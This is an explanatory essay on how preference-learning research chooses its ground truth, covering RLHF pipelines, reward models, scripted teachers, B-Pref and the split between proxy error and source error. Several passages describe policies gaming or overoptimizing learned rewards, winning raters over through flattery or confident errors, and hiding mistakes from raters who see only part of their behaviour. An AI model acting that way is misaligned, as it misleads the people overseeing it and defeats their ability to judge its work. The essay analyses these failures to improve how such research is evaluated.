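# What counts as ground truth in preference-learning research, and why it matters

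## How preference learning works and where a ground truth enters

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems from judgments about which behaviour is better. Researchers use it when people can recognize good behaviour but nobody can write down a formula for it, as with a helpful answer or a natural-looking walk. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn a text-predicting language model into ChatGPT. To tell whether such a method worked, researchers have to treat something as the correct account of what people want. This is the study's ground-truth source, and quite often it is a computer program.

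For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem faced by a company that sells powered exoskeletons. The company cannot validate a separate controller for every customer, but a single controller for everybody will neglect customers with unusual tastes. The paper's method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups based on how they label short clips of movement as good or bad, then trains one controller per group. It was tested with 30 users on four simulated walking and running robots. With noise-free labels, three or five controllers served the users better than either one shared controller or 30 individual ones.

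Each of the 30 users is simulated with three non-negative weights that add up to 1, one for each measured quality of a movement. For the simulated hopping robot, the qualities are energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait, each scored from 0 to 1. The program multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and labels the clip good if the total exceeds 0.5. In an invented example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a clip scoring 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 a total of 0.58, so the program labels it good. In some runs, the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error. After training, they used the same weighted sum to measure each user's satisfaction with the result.

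Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and leave real human preferences to future work. Their experiment tests whether the method can find hidden groups from only 50 or 100 labels per user. They could check the groups against the true weights, which nobody could do with people. But the experiment gives no evidence on whether someone wearing an exoskeleton judges a gait by a weighted sum of three qualities.

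### From comparisons to a trained system

PREC uses a good/bad label for each clip. Pairwise comparison is more common, and the modern version of it goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who found that people compare two clips more consistently than they score one. The pipeline has four steps:

1. The policy, meaning the system in training, produces outputs. These might be clips of a robot moving or several answers to one prompt.
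2. A labeller compares two of the outputs and picks the better one.
3. The researchers fit a reward model, a neural network that takes in an output and returns a single number, so that preferred outputs get higher numbers.
4. They train the policy to produce outputs that get high numbers from the reward model.

Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, so that there are sensible answers to compare, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model in step 3 saves labour, because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice and no one can grade all of it. In the 2017 experiments, labellers gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model provided the feedback for the rest.

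Step 3 needs a rule that converts numbers into predicted choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}$$

Suppose $r_A$ is 2 and $r_B$ is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the chance is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo scores predicts who wins, and a score means nothing without an opponent. (For a video clip, the reward in the formula is the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip.)

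The formula assumes that people almost never make mistakes when one output is much better than the other. Human raters sometimes make mistakes even on easy cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

Researchers fit the reward model by adjusting the network to minimize its average cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 73% and the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is 1.31. The calculation does not depend on whether the labeller was right. A reward model fitted to a tired contractor's choices will approximate those choices, and its loss can be as low as if the contractor had been careful.

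Step 4 usually means reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough rounds this process also finds outputs that the reward model overrates. Lambert calls the learned reward a proxy at best, and practitioners therefore keep the policy near its starting point by subtracting a penalty. They maximize

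$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. To estimate it, one samples outputs from the trained policy, works out how many times more probable each is now than it was at the start, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. If nothing has changed the answer is 0. If every sampled output has become ten times as probable, it is about 2.3. (Strictly speaking this is not a distance, since swapping the two policies changes the number.)

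Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model that doesn't change the policy. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score, and each extra answer is another that the reward model might overrate. The distribution of selected answers also has a KL divergence from the starting policy, so researchers can compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning at the same divergence.

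Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the starting policy. DPO optimizes the same penalized objective, with a reward model implicit in the policy's probabilities, so it depends on the labels just as much.

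### Labels and yardsticks

A ground truth enters this pipeline as the source of the labels in step 2 and as the standard for evaluating the finished policy after step 4. The learned reward is a poor standard for that evaluation because training has just pushed the policy towards whatever scores highly under that reward.

Christiano and colleagues distinguished two situations, depending on whether a known reward function generates the preferences. If one does, researchers can add up the policy's reward under that function and report a number. If not, they can only watch the behaviour and judge it. Christiano and colleagues wrote of the second case that "this is the situation where our approach would be practically useful". Precise measurement is therefore available mainly for tasks that don't need preference learning.

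The labels and the final grade can come from different sources. In the 2017 game experiments, contractors labelled some runs and a program labelled others, while the game's own reward graded both. More often, one source provides the labels and the grade. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns ten labelled pairs of clips into thousands by using a video model to match unlabelled clips to labelled ones. In its simulations, a program computes the ten labels from the benchmark's reward function, and the benchmark's scores and success rates then grade the policy. Across four locomotion datasets, these policies averaged 92.8, against 93.6 for policies trained on the true reward. For one of the four datasets, the researchers had to switch to human labels, because labels computed from the reward function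 did not work there for any of the baseline methods, even in large quantities.

Some language-model research also simulates users whose preferences are specified in advance. *PB-GRPO* (2026) gives each of its 128 training personas a hidden preference, such as wanting sympathetic listening more than immediate advice. One language model plays the persona over several turns, and a model acting as judge scores how well the conversation satisfied that preference. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) puts the same written profile in the prompt of the model that plays the user and in the prompt of the judge that compares answers afterwards. The judge is instructed to consider only matters such as style, tone and length, and not factual correctness, so a false answer could win the comparison.

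When one source fills both roles, a good score is evidence that the learned reward matches the source (low proxy error), but it gives no evidence about source error, the mismatch between the source and what people would endorse on reflection. In the exoskeleton example, if wearers care about motor noise and the three-quality formula omits it, the labels omit it too, the policy does not account for it, and the final satisfaction score is still high.

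People can also fill both roles. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated model answers two years earlier, and had them hold blind conversations with a model tuned to their own earlier ratings and with three other models. Tuning to the individual gave only marginal gains over tuning to everybody's pooled ratings. The researchers point out that the field typically evaluates such methods on simulated users. But their human participants rewarded sycophancy in the short term, so human ratings also differ from the target, which is what the researchers ultimately care about.

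### Why researchers use substitutes for people

People usually give cost as the reason, but costs vary widely. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 comparisons of short clips at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The 530 participants in *PRISM-X* earned £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or roughly £5,500 in total. Commercial data for language models is far more expensive. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, with much of the early batches thrown away. Cost can therefore be reason enough for an academic group working on chatbots, but it is a much weaker reason in simulated robotics. The 2017 contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so ten labels take less than a minute.

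Repeatability is probably the better argument for using a program as the teacher. Luu and colleagues compare nine preference-learning methods on eight datasets with five runs each, and such a comparison is fair only if the teacher behaves the same way every time. If the clips are fixed, researchers could gather human labels once and reuse them. But if the policy keeps producing new clips during training, as in the 2017 set-up, every run needs its own labeller, who has to keep up with the training. A program answers immediately and doesn't tire. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, accept this argument and want synthetic feedback to remain a core part of evaluation. But they object that many researchers use nothing else, and so never test their methods with labellers who get tired or distracted, respond late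 or disagree with each other.

Some studies add a small human check. *LEMUR* (2026) used two teachers, who each answered 200 queries in under half an hour. Both already knew the task and the method. One had written instructions to prefer fast running, and the other to prefer calm, low-effort motion. People therefore provided the labels, but the researchers chose the preferences. The paper presents this as a demonstration of feasibility, which seems right.

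The last reason, which would hold even if human labour were free, is that people have no reward function that an experimenter can read. Lambert contrasts asking who is president, which has a right answer, with choosing between two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, where no fact determines which is better. An experimenter can ask for another judgment, but it may differ because the wording changed or because the labeller has seen a hundred poems since. When a program defines the reward, the experimenter can look up the exact value of any output and measure how far the learned reward differs from it. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that such rewards generally exist only for benchmark tasks.

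Substitutes for human labels are also used outside experiments. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods are now labelled by a strong language model. He warns that such models tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own.

The sources that researchers use, in either role, are mostly these:

- A scripted teacher is a program that states preferences by comparing totals of a known reward function. Researchers call it an oracle when its answers are correct by stipulation.
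- A gold reward model is a fixed reward model, usually larger than the learned one, that takes the place of human labellers.
- An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, after either prompting or special training.
- Crowdworkers and users are people without special expertise, who judge outputs for pay or in the course of using a product.
- Experts are people with training in the subject of the output, such as doctors judging medical answers.
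- An answer key is a stored correct answer or an automatic test. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a reply entirely in lowercase, where a few lines of code can check which of two replies complied.

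## What "ground truth" means and the two errors it divides

The phrase "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where it means a measurement taken on site to check what a satellite or aircraft image seems to show. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, date that usage to the 1960s. In machine learning, the phrase now usually means the data that researchers treat as true. Preference learning often lacks a direct measurement to check against, since nobody can measure which of two apologies is better. Researchers in this field use "ground truth" in three senses, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what would show that a label is wrong.

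A stipulated ground truth can't be wrong, because the experimenter writes a reward function and declares that the teacher wants whatever scores highly under it. The exoskeleton users in the previous section were defined this way. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) does the same with text. Its simulated user is a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose prompt contains a preference profile and the statement that "this is EVERYTHING you know about yourself". The model might misread the profile, but there is no other user for the profile to misdescribe.

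If a label is the best available evidence about a fact, a better measurement could show that the label is wrong. Högberg and colleagues discuss a popular dataset that labels mushrooms edible or poisonous based on a field guide. Mushrooms of unknown edibility went into the poisonous class, and no record survives of which ones they were. A classifier that calls one of these edible is scored as wrong but may well be right. They also describe a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, which counts a crater as fresh only if an earlier image shows the same place without it. Some fresh craters therefore probably count as old because no spacecraft had photographed the site before the impact.

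In the third sense, people's judgment is itself the truth, and only their own further judgment could overturn it. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* contrasts two crowds. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The other crowd tagged 58,000 Reddit comments with emotions for a dataset called GoEmotions, where no independent measurement could check their answers. Five annotators read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. The final dataset kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so the official answer became "approval", which three of the five had not picked.

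What "ground truth" means depends on the claim a label is used to support, and the same label can support more than one claim. The label "approval" is a judgment under a particular counting rule when it records how readers take the comment. If it is used to state what the commenter felt, it is evidence about a fact and could be false. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, finds that some researchers avoid the issue by using "ground truth" for whatever labels the human or automatic labellers assigned. This definition works for running an experiment, but it leaves open whether a label could be wrong.

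### Oracle, gold label, true reward, human preference

Four related terms appear throughout the literature, and researchers don't always keep them apart.

- An oracle, as before, is correct by stipulation. Christiano and colleagues compared human feedback with "a synthetic oracle whose preferences over trajectories exactly reflect reward in the underlying task" (a trajectory is a stretch of behaviour). But Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, write of "an oracle preference annotator, e.g., human experts", which applies the word to people, who can be wrong.
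- A gold label usually combines several people's ratings of one item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) describes how evaluators "aggregate the ratings into a single, per-item gold label rating". Whether this is evidence or judgment depends on what the people were rating. The "gold" in "gold reward model" is more of a courtesy title. Yang and colleagues use such a model for labelling and for grading, and say plainly that it is "not the real ground truth".
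- A true reward is a function that a theory assumes to lie behind the choices. A theorem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) begins, "Let R be the true reward function and G the corresponding return function". The return is the total reward of a whole sequence. With real people, researchers see only the choices, and the existence of such a function is an assumption.
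- Human preference is what some group of people chose under some set of conditions. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and called the result "an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference". At best that holds for the preferences of people who visit such a site. It doesn't follow that the winning answers are correct, and Frick and colleagues built a separate test for correctness. To treat that as a preference test too, they had to assume that "expert humans would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones".

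### Proxy error and source error

For an output $y$, let $T(y)$ be its value by the target, $S(y)$ its score from the ground-truth source and $r(y)$ its learned reward. The gap between the learned reward and the target then splits into two parts:

$$r(y) - T(y) = \underbrace{[\,r(y) - S(y)\,]}_{\text{proxy error}} + \underbrace{[\,S(y) - T(y)\,]}_{\text{source error}}$$

Comparisons alone determine only differences in reward, so they don't provide the common scale that the subtraction requires. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore shifts every reward model so that the starting policy's average reward is zero.

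When one source supplies both the labels and the final grade, every number in the experiment depends only on $r$ and $S$. The results would be the same even if the target $T$ were the exact opposite.

An invented example with three answers to one question shows what this can do:

| Answer | Target value | Source score | Learned reward | Proxy error | Source error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
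| A: correct and plain | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| B: confident and wrong | −1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| C: nonsense that the proxy likes | −2 | −1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Optimizing the learned reward selects C, which has the highest learned reward at 0.9. The researchers then score C with the source and get −1.5. B had the highest source score, 0.8, so they detect overoptimization and record a loss of 2.3.

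They then collect more labels and train a larger reward model, until the learned reward equals the source score on every answer. The system now selects B. No answer has a higher source score than B, so the recorded loss is zero and the problem looks solved. But B scores −1 on the target and A scores 1, so the user's loss has fallen only from 3 to 2. More labels can't reduce it further, because the reward model already matches the source.

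The source's preference for B over A is slight, too. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.2 means the source chooses B 55% of the time, but a system that maximizes the reward will choose B every time.

The researchers can even record a loss when the system selects the best answer by the target. If C were removed and the learned reward mistakenly gave A 0.75, the system would select A, which is the best answer by the target, but the researchers would record a loss of 0.2 because the source prefers B.

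Gao and colleagues name both mismatches and say that their own set-up captures only the one between reward model and labels. One remedy is to grade with a second source. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 evaluate their trained models, and would count a model as "hacked" if the gold reward model's score rose while GPT-4's fell. This check works only to the extent that the two sources make different mistakes, and *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two of the strongest models gave the same answer 89% of the time, whereas human raters agreed 73% of the time. This is probably because the models rely on similar features of the text, which makes agreement between two such judges weaker evidence than it seems.

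### The carry-over argument

Few readers care how well a system satisfies a simulated teacher. They want to know whether the method would work with people, and the reasoning that gets them there, usually unstated, runs like this:

1. The method scores well by the source.
2. The source tracks the target on the outputs that the optimized system produces.
3. Therefore the method would serve people well.

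*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most papers to stating it. The team at Google DeepMind trained a small language model on choices made by a reward model, which was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from human feedback. The same reward model then computed the trained system's win rate on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the team's new algorithm matched what a standard pipeline achieved with 200,000, and the team extrapolates that a million choices would match a billion. They argue that because the reward model is far more complex than the model being trained, as people may be, the results are "more likely to carry over to real human choices".

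This is a reasonable argument about proxy error, because a complex source is hard to imitate and is therefore a demanding test of the learning algorithm. But a complex source can also prefer confident mistakes, so its complexity is weak evidence that its preferences match the target.

The experiment establishes that the method scores well, and the conclusion follows if the source tracks the target, so nearly all of the doubt is about whether it does. That premise is harder to support than it sounds, because it concerns the outputs of the *optimized* system, while researchers usually check a source on ordinary outputs from before the training. Training then searches for the highest-scoring outputs, including those the source overrates. In the three-answer example, the source agrees with the target on two of the three pairs, ranking both A and B above C. Its one mistake is the order of A and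 B, at the top of the ranking, where a good optimizer ends up. A better method may also make the premise less likely to hold, because it searches more effectively for high scores.

To infer only that one algorithm would beat another with people, it is enough that the source's errors don't favour the winner. So Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving could hold with people even if their simulator's preferences match people's poorly. There is some encouraging evidence from robotics. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proves its results for a person with a fixed reward function who rates without error. When real participants rated behaviour in two robotic tasks, the method still beat an earlier one that learns from ratings, although the participants varied a lot.

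Luu and colleagues' method averaged 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human teachers on the same simulated tasks. Most of the difference comes from one walking task, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The benchmark graded both versions, so the comparison shows that human labels can replace scripted ones but does not test the benchmark as a standard. These tasks are also an easy test of oversight, because an observer can see whether the robot is walking.

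### How sources differ from people

Whether the tracking premise is plausible depends on how the source differs from the people it replaces. A typical automatic source has complete information, is unaffected by fatigue or persuasion, makes only random errors, if any, and gives judgments that reflect one consistent view. Each of these properties hides a failure that human oversight would have. A source that is worse than people in one of these respects exaggerates the corresponding failure.

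A scripted teacher reads the simulator's full state, so a policy gains nothing by concealing its mistakes. Lang and colleagues point out that earlier theory assumed human raters also see everything. If they do, and their choices follow the usual formula, enough comparisons determine the return of every sequence up to a constant, and so determine the best policy. Experiments with a source that sees everything therefore can't reveal when a policy would look good only because a rater sees just part of what it did. Conversely, a judge that reads only the final answer makes concealment look too easy when a real reviewer could open the files or run the code.

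It matters how tiredness changes raters' labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain could shift many raters' choices in the same direction. In their model, the chance of choosing an answer depends on the rater's state, and the reward model learns the average over all states. Suppose rested raters choose A over B 60% of the time, tired raters choose it 40% of the time, and 70% of the labels come from tired raters. The average is 46%, so the reward model scores B higher, and collecting a million more labels under the same conditions won't change that. Checks of agreement between raters won't reveal the problem either if everyone is tired. This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little public evidence about strain in preference ranking. Labels from a source that doesn't tire wouldn't show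 the effect, if it exists. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead treats fatigue as noise. It replaces between 25% and 100% of its training labels with random ones and gives fatigue as one possible cause. The higher rates surely exaggerate the effect of tiredness, since a tired person can still tell a good answer from gibberish.

Random errors are convenient because they preserve the order of the answers. In *B-Pref* by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), a benchmark for preference-based robot learning, one simulated teacher reverses 10% of its answers at random. If a careful teacher would choose A with probability $p$, this one chooses A with probability $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$, which is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the better answer still wins with enough labels. Human errors depend more on the question. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*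 (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and its estimates of the share of noisy labels range from 1.4% in one public dataset to 48% in another. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also describes real-world noise as often systematic. If raters consistently prefer one kind of bad answer, the reward model will learn to reward it, a problem that tests with random errors don't reveal. Such tests can also exaggerate the harm from mistakes, because random reversals are as likely on obvious cases as on close calls. Lee and colleagues found that existing algorithms often did badly with error-prone teachers, but people who err mostly on close calls might do less damage.

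Persuasion hardly arises when the reward is a sum of distances and speeds, because looking impressive doesn't change a robot's score. It does arise with text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may reward a confident answer that is wrong, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win. An experiment won't reveal flattery or manipulation if its source of ground truth is immune to them, or if the policy is too weak to manipulate anyone. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models incapable of actively gaming the reward model, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. A gullible judge causes the opposite problem, because a policy can win it over with tricks that would fail on any person.

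The simulated user with the written profile has one consistent view and is instructed not to invent preferences that the profile doesn't mention. People are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who repeated their comparisons three days later chose the same side only 68% of the time. With a consistent source, researchers won't see labels that have no settled preference behind them, or conflicts between groups of users. The study with the written profiles also includes an adversarial user, which is instructed to contradict its profile and change its answers from one turn to the next. This user is useful as a stress test but exaggerates how inconsistent people are.

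### Taste, contested values and facts that nobody can check

Dividing error into proxy error and source error assumes that the target gives each output a definite value. This assumption is questionable in three kinds of cases.

In matters of taste, the target is the person's own considered choice, so a label from that person should carry little source error. But the choice may vary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that somebody who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on this preference can be defensible. The target is then a probability, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a reward gap of 1.1. Source error is still possible, because some of the variation may come from influences the person would reject, such as which answer appeared first on the screen. A policy that maximizes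 the reward will also choose A every time, which someone who prefers B one time in four may not want.

When values are contested, there is more than one target. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose 60% of raters want a blunt answer and 40% want a gentle one, and the researchers take a majority vote. The resulting label has no source error relative to the larger group's target, but a serious one relative to the smaller group's. Source error therefore has meaning here only relative to a specified group's target, and researchers who aggregate the votes have chosen a target even if they don't say so. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* argues that where raters disagree on principle, a gold label may not exist.

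The situation is almost the reverse when no rater can check a fact, such as whether a long computer program contains a flaw that none of the available reviewers could find. The target and the size of the source error are both definite, but nobody can calculate that error. Switching to the judgment sense of ground truth, in which the better program is the one reviewers prefer, would remove the source error by definition but leave the flaw in the program. A similar redefinition turned "unknown" into "poisonous" in the mushroom dataset. Collecting more labels doesn't help either, since Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons from raters with a partial view train a policy to look good to those raters. Högberg and colleagues mention the same puzzle for developers, who rely on people to supply the labels for training and testing a system that is supposed to surpass them.

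This third case matters most for overseeing capable systems, and it is where studies with a stipulated truth say least.

### When a stipulated truth is enough

Stipulated truth can be defended because many studies are about algorithms, not people. They test whether an algorithm can recover a reward function from labels generated by that function, and how many labels it needs. Experimenters can check this only if they know the reward function, which is why Lee and colleagues built their benchmark around simulated teachers.

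Some questions can hardly be answered without simulation. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies how to learn from several experts when some are unreliable. It simulates three types of expert: one tends to prefer the better behaviour, one answers at random, and one tends to prefer the worse. Because the researchers assigned the types, they can check whether the algorithm learns to trust the first, ignore the second and reverse the third's answers. With human experts, they would first have to find out who was unreliable, which is the problem the algorithm is meant to solve.

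I find this defence convincing as long as the conclusion stays conditional, because the tracking premise then drops out of the argument.

Testing with a simulated teacher supports claims of the form "if preferences come from a function like this one, the algorithm recovers them". Even a failure with a perfect teacher needs careful interpretation. On a difficult four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that teachers who declared ties or skipped unhelpful comparisons were more useful than the perfect teacher, or oracle, which always picks a winner.

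The defence weakens when an algorithm's advantage depends on a property that human labellers lack. Yang and colleagues found that the pairs of answers most worth labelling were those that the model in training scored most similarly. Their gold reward model can label these pairs as consistently as any others. People probably find many of them close, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded its participants' slight preferences from its tests because they were too inconsistent when the comparisons were repeated. With human labellers, the same strategy could spend the budget on the least reliable labels.

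## Scripted teachers that know the true reward

Scripted teachers, which prefer the clip with the larger total reward, are the usual ground-truth source in simulated robotics and video games, where the benchmark comes with a reward function. For two clips $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ of $H$ steps each, the teacher chooses the first when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^0 > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^1$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The learning algorithm receives the choice but never the rewards.

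Unlike people, this teacher makes no mistakes, so some researchers have programmed mistakes into it, and a few have compared it with people on the same tasks.

### Artificial mistakes in B-Pref

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues built six teachers from one short algorithm. For each pair of clips, the program does the following:

1. If even the better clip's total is below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it gives no label. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
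2. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, using the probability below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses the result. This imitates a slip, such as pressing the wrong key.

The probability in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^0\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^0\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^1\right)}$$

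The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the larger sum. At zero the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes the oracle. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted. The last step of the clip counts in full, the step before it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one before that by $\gamma^2$, and so on, as if the viewer mainly remembered the end of the clip.

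Suppose one clip has step rewards of 2.2, 0 and 0, and the other has 0, 0 and 2. The totals are 2.2 and 2, so the oracle chooses the first. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the three steps have weights of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first clip is then worth 1.78 and the second is still worth 2, so the short-sighted teacher chooses the second. With $\beta$ at 1 and no discounting, the gap of 0.2 between the totals gives the first clip a 55% chance of being chosen.

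| Teacher | What differs from the oracle | Answer for this pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | Nothing | First |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | First, 55% of the time |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | First, 90% of the time |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Second |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ above zero (say 3) | No label |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ above zero (say 0.5) | Tie |

The thresholds of 3 and 0.5 are invented. Rewards have different scales in different benchmarks, so Lee and colleagues set both thresholds at a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length. The thresholds therefore rise as the policy improves. However, Lee and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 1 on every task, so the Stoc teacher is hard to interpret because its error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the gap would be 2 and the same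 teacher would choose the first clip 88% of the time.

The short-sightedness is fairly severe. In a 50-step clip, the length used for the walking tasks, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. In steady walking, where one moment looks much like the next, this weighting may rarely change which clip wins. It would matter more for a clip that starts well and ends in a fall.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms with each teacher on two walking tasks and two robot arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose labels are never wrong, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On one walking task with 500 labels, label smoothing, which trains the reward model to treat each choice as 95% certain instead of 100%, barely helped with the Mistake teacher.

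So an algorithm that looks efficient with perfect labels can perform poorly when one label in ten is wrong, and testing only with an oracle would not have revealed this. But every B-Pref teacher, even one that makes errors, still bases its answers on the true reward, which is also used to grade the algorithm.

### People and programs on the same tasks

Christiano and colleagues had already compared human labels with synthetic labels from an oracle in 2017. On eight simulated robotics tasks, they trained policies from 700 human comparisons and, separately, from 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because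 it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

People clearly beat the oracle on one robotics task, making a four-legged robot called Ant move. Contractors were told to judge the robot first on whether it stood upright and second on its speed. The benchmark's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning than the human judgments. Favoring an upright stance is an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate progress so that a learner finds the goal sooner.

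The same study used seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels for each. On most of them, policies trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on oracle labels or slightly worse, and often matched policies trained on 40% fewer oracle labels. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it gets little reward to learn from. Human labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy outperformed one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that one- to two-second clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

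These results deserve some caution because each human curve is a single run, while the synthetic curves average three or five. An author also did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks. The set-up limited how much people and the program could disagree. The instructions told contractors what counted as good, for instance that the Hopper robot's centre should move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The researchers also removed the original reward functions' penalty on large torques in the robot's joints, because nobody can see torque in a video. The comparison therefore measures how well people apply a goal that is visible on screen and has been explained to them.

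Human feedback did worse a year later in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The study trained policies on nine Atari games, starting from recordings of an expert player and then adding up to 6,800 comparisons, which took about nine hours of work at 750 labels an hour. Contractors' labels led to better results than the synthetic oracle's only on Beamrider. Their results were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and similar on the rest. Again, there was only one human run per condition.

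Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes when a policy trained this way gets a poor score:

1. The reward model fits the labels badly.
2. The policy fails to maximize the learned reward.
3. The labeller makes mistakes.
4. The labeller wants something other than what the game's score measures.

The first two causes can occur with any teacher, and the last two only with people. To separate them, the researchers plotted learned reward against the true score. With synthetic labels, the learned reward matched the true score reasonably well in most games, which largely rules out the first cause. They then had the oracle give random wrong answers at various rates. Their human labellers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, and random errors at that rate made little difference in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where few comparisons carry any information because rewards are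 rare, and wrong answers did serious damage.

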